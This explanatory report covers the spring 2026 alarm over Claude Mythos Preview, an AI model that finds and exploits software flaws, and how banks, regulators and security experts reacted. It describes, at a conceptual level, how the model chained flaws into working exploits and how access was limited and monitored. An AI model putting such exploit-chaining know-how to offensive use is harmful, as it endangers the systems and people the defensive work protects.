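# The alarm over Claude Mythos and AI-powered cyberattacks, May 2026

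## Software flaws, exploits and Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The American company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so the company did not release it to the public and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. By May, the fear that such a model could greatly strengthen criminals and hostile states had spread from security specialists to banks, governments and the general press, though many practitioners called the reaction overblown.

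Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a software flaw from when a programmer introduces it until the last user removes it.

### The life of a flaw

All large programs contain mistakes, most of them a nuisance at worst. A *vulnerability* is a mistake that could let someone make the software do what its owner did not allow. It can remain in a program for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes one in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security that is often used to run firewalls. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets one computer tell another which stretches of a transmission have arrived. Their code checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic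 overflowed, and two comparisons that should never both succeed did. The system then tried to write to a place in memory that did not exist and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine over the internet could crash it this way as often as they liked.

A harmless quirk in code can become dangerous later. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video, had contained a questionable assumption since 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it.

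Someone then has to find the flaw. For years this was slow and expensive because a person had to analyse the code and test it for weaknesses by hand, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a briefing from the AI policy institute IAPS. Few people had the skill to do this well, so they never examined most code closely. Automated tools helped, chiefly by feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes, but they had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw.

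Whoever finds a vulnerability can report it, sell it or keep it. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about is called a *zero-day*, and no fix exists for it. IAPS points out that selling often pays more than reporting, because many open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse, and whose maintainers are often volunteers) pay finders little or nothing, while brokers, criminals and governments pay well.

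To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an *exploit*, which is working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw to gain access, run commands or crash a system. Writing one can be harder than finding the flaw. For example, the core of the Linux operating system loads at a random place in memory, so an attacker who has found a way to overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting. They need another flaw that leaks an address, and perhaps two more after that, and must make them all work in sequence, which is called chaining. According to IAPS, a sophisticated exploit can take a human expert days or weeks to write, and some flaws never yield one. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a useful exploit. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, an online journal of law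 and policy.

A severity grade measures how much damage a vulnerability could allow, and *high* and *critical* are the top two grades on the usual scale. A critical flaw may have no exploit and no attacker interested in it.

Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed normally follows *coordinated disclosure*, telling the maker privately and publishing only after a fix or a set time. The time limit keeps the maker from ignoring the report indefinitely. Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus a further 45. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, an American centre that handles such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. During validation, the maker checks that the report is real and decides how urgent it is. Remediation usually means a *patch*, a software update that removes the vulnerability.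 Once the flaw is public, it usually has a number in the *CVE* catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can identify it. CVE-2026-4747, for example, is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, another free operating system. It let a stranger take complete control of certain file servers.

OpenBSD's developers patched their old flaw on 25 March 2026. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) looked up the change in the project's public records and found one check, added a few weeks earlier, among lines up to 27 years old.

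A software maker does not control when its patches are deployed. Each owner of an affected machine has to install the patch, and until they do, the vulnerability is an *N-day*, meaning that it is publicly known and fixable but still open on that machine. Publishing a patch increases the danger to owners who are slow to install it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days. Owners can have practical reasons for delay. A hospital or a water company, for example, may have to take equipment out of service to update it. IAPS cites a survey from the security company TXOne Networks of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15 percent applied patches monthly or more often, and nearly half named a lack of staff or expertise as a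 main obstacle.

### WannaCry

WannaCry is the best-known case of a software flaw causing harm after a patch was released. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, written an exploit for it and kept both for its own operations. Microsoft learned of the flaw and released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group that had obtained the agency's exploit put it online. On 12 May, just over eight weeks after the patch, attackers released a program that used the exploit to copy itself from computer to computer, locked the files on each one and demanded payment in bitcoin. Two days later, Microsoft said in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that its update had protected newer Windows systems and those that updated automatically, but that many computers around the world still lacked it.

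The attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run NHS hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, some because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution and used pen and paper instead. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated from these that the total was more than 19,000. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption could have been worse, but that evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines.

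NHS Digital, which oversaw the health service's computer systems, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a fix was available. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them failed, but it had no power to make them act.

The flaw that WannaCry exploited was a zero-day when an intelligence agency first used it, but an N-day by the time WannaCry shut down hospital computers. A tool for finding more vulnerabilities would not have helped those hospitals, because they had not installed the fix that was already available. Attackers who could turn a new patch into an exploit within hours would not have needed to wait for a stolen exploit.

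### What Mythos Preview is

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, like its earlier Claude models, and people can use it for writing, programming or scientific questions. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and that the ability "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They add that the same improvements made it better at writing patches.

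This is plausible. Spotting a flaw means seeing the difference between what code does and what its author meant it to do, and any good programmer needs that skill. But the details of the training are private, so outsiders can't check the claim. If Anthropic is right, other developers' models will gain similar hacking ability as they get better at programming, whether or not the developers want it. Some developers have also sought this ability deliberately. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026).

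Anthropic's researchers used a simple method to hunt for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. They essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read it, guessed at weaknesses and ran the program to test the guesses. A copy that found something wrote a report with a sample exploit, and a final copy judged whether the flaw was real and important.

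### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also said that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

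Readers could check very little of this at the time. Almost all the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes instead. These are short codes that reveal nothing about a document but can later prove that its owner already had it. They concede that a hash proves nothing about what the document contains. Readers could inspect only the few flaws that already had a patch, such as the one in OpenBSD.

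Anthropic held the model back because the skills that make it useful to defenders would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. The company expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published that August, described this as "a window of time" to find and fix vulnerabilities before comparable models became widely available. Anthropic still hoped to sell models of this class to the public once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first.

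Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, according to the system card, the technical report the company publishes with each major model. That left room for suspicion about its motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the launch with that of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. It said both launches had "elements of a publicity stunt", though the caution might be justified. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought the restriction was reasonable, partly because maintainers of important open-source software were already getting many good vulnerability reports written by AI models that anyone could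 use.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave out access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a much larger second group in June, put the initial total at roughly 50. IAPS noted that the named partners were mostly information technology companies, and that the big manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, seemed to be missing.

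Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, about five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, previously the company's best model. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software security. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

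Partners could use the model only for defensive work, including searching their own and open-source code for vulnerabilities, and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. This work looks much like a real attack, and writing an exploit is often the surest way to find out whether a flaw matters. Anthropic therefore used automatic monitors to detect misuse, from writing self-spreading programs to ordinary vulnerability hunting, but did not let them block anything. Limiting the model to defensive use thus depended on choosing trustworthy partners and monitoring what they did.

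### Three views of the consequences

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about who benefits. Some, including IAPS, think attackers gain greatly, because models like Mythos automate work that used to need scarce experts and defenders cannot patch fast enough. Sceptics think the alarm was overstated, because attackers have only ever needed a small share of the available flaws and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable. Carlini and colleagues expect a rough transition but are among those who think defenders will gain most in the end, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before software is released.

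## How the alarm spread, March to May 2026

The public learned of Mythos by accident, twelve days before Anthropic announced it.

### The leak of 26 March

Anthropic publishes its blog through an off-the-shelf content management system, which makes every uploaded file public unless the user changes a setting. Staff had left close to 3,000 unpublished files public, including a draft post about a model called Claude Mythos. Fortune asked a Cambridge security researcher to assess the files and told Anthropic, which then shut off public access. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported what the draft contained.

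In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of models that could exploit vulnerabilities far faster than defenders could respond, so it planned to give defenders access first. Its spokesperson confirmed only that Anthropic was testing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and was being deliberate about how to release it. By that evening, it was established that the model existed and that Anthropic was worried enough to have drafted a warning, but Nolan's article described no flaw that the model had found and no test by an outsider.

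Shares in security companies fell the next day. By mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler had each lost between 5 and 6 percent and Tenable more than 8 percent, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*. Nolan reported that investors worried capable AI models would reduce demand for traditional security products, as they had a month earlier when Anthropic launched its Claude Code Security tool. Analysts at the bank Berenberg thought the functions under discussion were not new in principle, because Claude already helped developers find and fix flaws as they wrote code.

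### The meeting at the US Treasury

Nolan cites a report by the news site Axios that Anthropic had also privately warned top US government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely in 2026.

On 7 April, the day of the public announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to a meeting at the Treasury in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

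The meeting, which Bloomberg called urgent, was also convenient because many of the executives were already in town for a meeting of their lobby group. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, made the same point when he confirmed the meeting on Fox News, saying that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury", as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported.

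The meeting was news because the country's two most senior financial officials had taken the warning seriously enough to pass it on in person. The reports contained no new technical facts about the model. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples related specifically to financial institutions. The closest example was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

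Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Given that dispute, it seems unlikely that officials held the meeting to help Anthropic promote its model, but this doesn't show that they had good evidence of their own. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests that they hadn't yet. Anthropic itself had made any wider release conditional on new safeguards.

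News of the meeting came out on 9 and 10 April and quickly spread beyond the specialist press. On American breakfast television, Good Morning America's *New Anthropic model raising alarm for cyberattacks* (2026) reported on the meeting on 10 April. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks about Mythos the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed cautious, limited releases as marketing, but that most thought AI hacking had reached a dangerous point even without Mythos. They believed models that anyone could use could already carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes in minutes. If so, Mythos was less special than the headlines suggested, and withholding it offered less protection.

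### London and the spring meetings

On Sunday 12 April the Financial Times reported that officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, were holding urgent talks about Mythos with major banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The newspaper cited two people briefed on the talks. The Bank, the Authority and the UK NCSC declined to comment, according to Reuters' *UK regulators rush to assess risks of latest Anthropic AI model*.

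The next day, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) gave a calmer account. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which the Bank and financial firms prepare for disruption, was due to discuss Mythos at its next meeting, within two weeks.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. On 14 April he said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He thought he had woken up to this news "last Friday". Anthropic had made its announcement three days before that, but reports of the Washington meeting were widespread on the Friday. If he remembered correctly,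 he may have noticed Mythos because other officials had.

On 15 April two British ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited a test of Mythos by someone other than Anthropic, which American officials had not offered in public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. The ministers added that AISI estimated the capabilities of the most advanced models were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They warned that AI was starting to do work that had once needed a small number of highly skilled criminals.

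Their advice was much less dramatic. They told businesses to take the same steps as against traditional threats: discuss cyber risk at board level, rehearse for a serious incident, get certified under the government's basic security scheme and sign up for free warnings from the UK NCSC. They wrote that most successful attacks exploit outdated software, weak passwords or missing backups. The advice is sensible if better AI mainly leads more attackers to exploit these same weaknesses. It would help less against an attacker who could find new flaws at will in fully updated software.

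techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that Richard Horne, the head of the UK NCSC, published his own letter in the Financial Times at the same time, urging organisations to raise their security standards. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. Ofcom also cited AISI's evaluation, but said AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, so a company that received both letters would have had trouble telling how much had changed.

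Finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most had expected to discuss the war in the Middle East, but concern about Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had already warned that the international monetary system was unprepared for growing cyber risks from AI, according to the OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026).

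Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared the problem with the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that the war had disrupted. He told the BBC that ministers knew where the strait was and how large it was, whereas Mythos was an "unknown, unknown". The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reprinted the interview. Another version on the site also mentioned experts who wanted more testing before anyone drew conclusions about the model's abilities.

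On 22 April the British resilience group met and announced that the financial industry was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). British banks had not been able to try the model on their own systems, so the group was judging their general readiness. A day later, Fortune ran *Former national cyber director* (2026), an opinion piece by Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director. Its headline was that Mythos "can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready".

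### The IMF's warning of 7 May

On 5 May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that financial companies and other organisations had six to 12 months to fix the vulnerabilities in their software, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*. Two days later, the IMF explained how AI-powered cyberattacks could grow into a financial crisis.

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that AI makes it more likely that an attack will hit many banks at once. Banks share technology such as software, cloud services and payment networks, so a flaw in one of these can expose many institutions, and AI can find and exploit flaws faster than their owners can patch them. If several institutions went down together, payments could stop and confidence could fall. Firms short of cash might then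 have to sell assets quickly, pushing down prices for everyone else. The IMF called this a potential "macro-financial shock".

The IMF also gave two reasons why this had not happened yet. Few people had access to the most capable models, and the specialised, closed software that banks use is harder to attack than open-source code. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. Its warning set out a chain of plausible steps, but it cited no AI-driven attack that had led from a software flaw to a financial panic.

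Some news reports were less careful. Computer Weekly wrote that AI-powered attacks "could create a worldwide financial crisis", which was blunter than the IMF's wording. Dawn's headline, *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats*, used "inevitable" more broadly than the IMF had. The IMF had written that defences "will inevitably be breached" to explain why banks should limit how far an intruder can get and practise recovering.

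### What the banks were finding

On 12 May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) described what Mythos was finding at a handful of the largest American banks, which had access to it by then. One person with knowledge of the findings said the model had found several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities, ranked low to moderate. But several sources said it was expert at chaining such weaknesses into a serious one, so banks could no longer leave the minor ones for later.

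Banks were patching some flaws within days, when they might previously have taken weeks. They were also under pressure to replace old software that its makers no longer supported. Two sources said the extra work could mean taking systems offline more often, though banks would try to limit the disruption.

Smaller banks could not easily do the same. The model was expensive, and one source said these banks lacked the computing power to use it, though the larger banks were sharing some of what they learned. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that even his team had spent a whole weekend working out how best to use Mythos before looking for flaws.

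A senior bank regulator told Reuters that the model was as powerful as expected. This was more than anyone had been able to report in April, but nearly all of it came from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment on the banks' findings. Reuters did not report that any criminal had used the flaws. Readers also could not tell how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited, or how many a cheaper tool would also have found.

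### Europe, the G7 and the Financial Stability Board

The next day Frank Elderson, a senior banking supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), called Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity". In the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview mostly about other matters, he said this was because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own at unprecedented speed and scale, combine minor flaws into attacks that used to take a team of experts several days, and turn a new patch into an attack within hours instead of weeks. He told banks to fix even minor vulnerabilities right away.

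Elderson prefaced all this with "on the basis of our current understanding" and acknowledged that euro area banks had no access to the model. He suggested that they look for clues in how other banks, especially those with access, were changing their priorities. A US bank that had used Mythos gave euro area lenders a presentation on 26 May, according to a Reuters report on radio station WDEZ's website. Luis de Guindos, the ECB's vice-president, came away with the message that banks would need to spend more on cybersecurity for the long term.

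Spain's central bank made a more cautious case in its spring review of financial stability, one that did not depend on Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos might not prove markedly better than existing tools. It argued that even then, the model would be another step in a steady improvement in what both legitimate users and attackers could do, and that other advanced tools would probably follow.

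On 18 May, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief the FSB's members on the cyber vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified. Bailey had requested the briefing, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors were meeting in Paris at the time. In their communiqué, G7 (2026), they assigned an existing group of cyber experts to map the risks and opportunities of AI and, "where appropriate", to improve information sharing. The passage came late in a long document, after lines on the risks of quantum computing, and did not name Mythos.

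Officials and reporters named Mythos. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 had agreed to exchange more information in light of models "such as Mythos", according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) also reported that the G7 would draw up specific countermeasures before its June summit.

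The authorities kept raising the subject after May. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) developed the IMF's argument at the end of June in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. They worried less about new types of attack than about the speed and breadth of familiar ones. On 31 August, Bailey told the G20 that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system, Seers reported for Reuters.

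### Why the story spread so far

Anthropic emphasized the dangers of its own product, whereas companies usually play them down. This gave journalists an unusually simple story and made the company's claim sound like an admission. Anthropic announced that the model had found flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", and the phrase was repeated often that spring. S&P Global (2026) quoted it as Anthropic's claim when writing about banks, but the IMF, in its post of 7 May, stated as fact that Mythos could find and exploit such flaws.

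Officials then gave reporters, few of whom could assess an exploit, events they could easily report, such as the Treasury Secretary calling in the heads of the big banks. Each such step also made it harder for the next authority to stay silent. A regulator who warns about a danger that never arrives suffers some embarrassment, while one who says nothing before a disaster may lose their job. This is a good reason for officials to speak early, but it also means that their warnings were not independent pieces of evidence. Most of the authorities relied on the same two sources, Anthropic's own account and AISI's test.

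Ordinary people could easily imagine the danger to banks, because a technical failure can stop customers from paying for things. Banks run old systems alongside new ones and depend on technology for almost everything they do. They also have powerful supervisors who meet regularly and speak in public. The alarm reached finance ministers in ten days, which would not have happened with a similar weakness in, say, a maker of factory equipment.

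Hardly anyone could check the claims about Mythos, because access to the model was restricted. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 21 April that even CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, did not have access. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reported that British banks were still waiting on 29 May. Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the matter seemed to be caught up in a process with the US administration.

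Practitioners who thought policymakers and the press were overstating the evidence focused on this gap. Schneier (2026), a well-known security technologist, thought Anthropic's decision to restrict the model was the kind of responsible behaviour researchers had long asked for, but he complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". For example, Anthropic said that Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship model. Schneier pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often the model had flagged harmless code as dangerous. If nine reports in ten were wrong, a team of maintainers would spend most of its time on false alarms, and an attacker without the skill to tell good reports from bad would gain much less than the headlines implied.

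## The case that Mythos would greatly strengthen attackers

Few of the people alarmed by Mythos set out their whole argument in one place. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, an article for the American foreign policy institute the Council on Foreign Relations, came closest. With the gaps filled in from Anthropic's documents and the warnings of national agencies, the argument goes like this:

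1. An AI model can now find serious flaws cheaply and in bulk.
2. It can turn many of them into working exploits with little or no human help.
3. People without security training can direct it.
4. Patches reach users slowly.
5. Comparable models will soon be in many hands.

Therefore successful attacks will rise, at least for a time.

The argument depends on all of these steps. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would mostly help the people who fix them. If users installed every patch within hours, attackers would have little time to use a newly published flaw. And if only Anthropic's chosen partners ever had such a model, criminals would gain nothing from it.

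### Finding flaws in bulk

The evidence that searching for software flaws has become cheap comes mainly from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. A profitable criminal group could afford either search.

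National agencies quickly accepted the general point. Two days after the announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote that the cost, effort and expertise required to find and exploit flaws were "steadily decreasing", whereas Anthropic had written that they had "dropped dramatically". Like most official warnings that spring, the agency's warning relied on Anthropic's own account of the model.

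### From flaw to working exploit

Anthropic's most detailed public example of an exploit for a new flaw is the attack on FreeBSD's file server. The server copied part of each incoming request into a 96-byte space but accepted up to 400 bytes. An attacker could therefore overwrite adjacent memory and control what the server did next.

Reaching the faulty code was harder, because an attacker first had to know the machine's identifying number and the time it had started. Guessing these could have taken about four billion attempts. Mythos Preview found that the server answers another kind of request before checking who sent it, and that the answer contains enough information to work out both values. The attack was more than 1,000 bytes long, but a single request had room for only 200 bytes of it, so the model split it across six requests.

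According to Carlini and colleagues, this took several hours, and no human helped after the initial instruction. An outside company had got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

The FreeBSD server was an unusually easy target because it lacked two common protections against this type of attack. Linux was harder to attack. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. It could, however, give a user who already had access to a machine complete control of it. Anthropic's own results therefore support the claim that the model can exploit many flaws unaided, but not the claim that it can break into any system.

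In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier thought defenders still had an advantage because it is easier for an AI to find a flaw and fix it than to find one and write an exploit for it. He expected this advantage to shrink as better models became public. He called the launch "very much a PR play", but wrote that everyone panicking about the consequences was right about the problem, if not necessarily about the timing.

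### Attackers without training

One anecdote did the most to spread the idea that anyone could now be a hacker. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Goldstein repeated the story as evidence that this ability was no longer limited to experts.

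Schneier warned of a world in which many attackers have abilities that "far outstrip their skills". In June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, similarly wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". They said business leaders should think in months, not years.

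The anecdote is weaker evidence than it sounds. Engineers at an AI company are skilled programmers who know how to get good work out of a model, even if they have never studied security. Anthropic did not say how many tried or how often they failed. An exploit is also only part of a crime. The Australian Signals Directorate noted on 30 April that in AISI's tests the model often got stuck in more complex networks and needed extra guidance, so an expert user still made a difference.

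### Slow patches and fast imitators

The case for alarm relies heavily on N-days, publicly known flaws that attackers can locate by studying the patch. In 2025 the UK NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said that the time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Carlini and colleagues later gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits, which combined several flaws, took under a day and cost less than $2,000 to produce.

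Finding more flaws also means more patches to install. By 22 May, Anthropic said that progress on security was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them. Ollie Whitehouse, the UK NCSC's technology chief, had already warned organisations of a coming surge of updates, as Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reported.

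People alarmed by Mythos worry most about infrastructure. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Goldstein that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, partly because changing one component can cause others to fail. He was most concerned that models like Mythos make it "much easier for non-state actors to take down critical infrastructure".

Criminals can't benefit from any of this without access to such a model, but Anthropic expected rivals to catch up soon. On 5 May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that other AI labs were one to three months behind and Chinese models perhaps six to 12, Fortune (2026) reported. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, expected criminals and hostile states to have these abilities soon. Her agency had spoken to Anthropic's developers but had not been able to test the model, according to heise online's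 *Anthropic AI Mythos*.

The Australian Signals Directorate went further, writing that researchers had already used cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. It concluded that it was "no longer safe" to assume that attackers would lag by many months. But this evidence was about finding flaws, and Anthropic had claimed that Mythos's larger advance was in exploiting them.

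Goldstein gave two reasons for thinking that containment would probably fail. The much better one is that leading AI companies have usually matched each other's advances within months. The other is that Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its own code in March, which is a poor argument because a model's abilities are in the numbers produced by its training, not in the company's program code.

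### Labour and computing costs

Much of the alarm depends on an economic argument that is older than Mythos. Most people ignore most security advice, yet most of them don't get hacked on any given day. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explained that criminals have to make a profit, so their average gain per attack, counting the failures, must exceed their average cost. He called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". Many technically possible attacks never happen because they would lose money.

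Skilled labour is a large part of that cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, considered what happens when a language model does the work instead. Their simple formula is:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Attacking a program with 10,000 users takes less work than attacking one with ten million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, even though its makers defend it better. Obscure software often has many security holes, but its users have been fairly safe because nobody could earn enough by attacking them.

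Suppose 300 dental practices use the same appointment program, and a criminal who broke into all of them could extort an average of $200 per practice, including those that refuse to pay. The program and all the numbers, here and below, are invented.

| | Skilled people do the work | A model does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Takings from 300 practices | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit | $100,000 | $20,000 |
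| Profit or loss | −$40,000 | +$40,000 |
| Practices needed to break even | 500 | 100 |

The dentists' software is now worth attacking, even though it is no less secure than before. The same is true of every similar program with between 100 and 500 customers. A program with 100,000 customers was already worth attacking, so the criminal only saves some money on it.

The table leaves out the work of turning access into money after the break-in, which Herley stressed is much harder than it looks. For example, banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need people to receive the money and pass it on. They run out of these people long before they run out of passwords. If negotiating and moving the money cost another $150 per practice, the attack on the dentists would lose $5,000 even with the model. Cheaper exploits matter less when exploits were only a small part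 of an attack's total cost.

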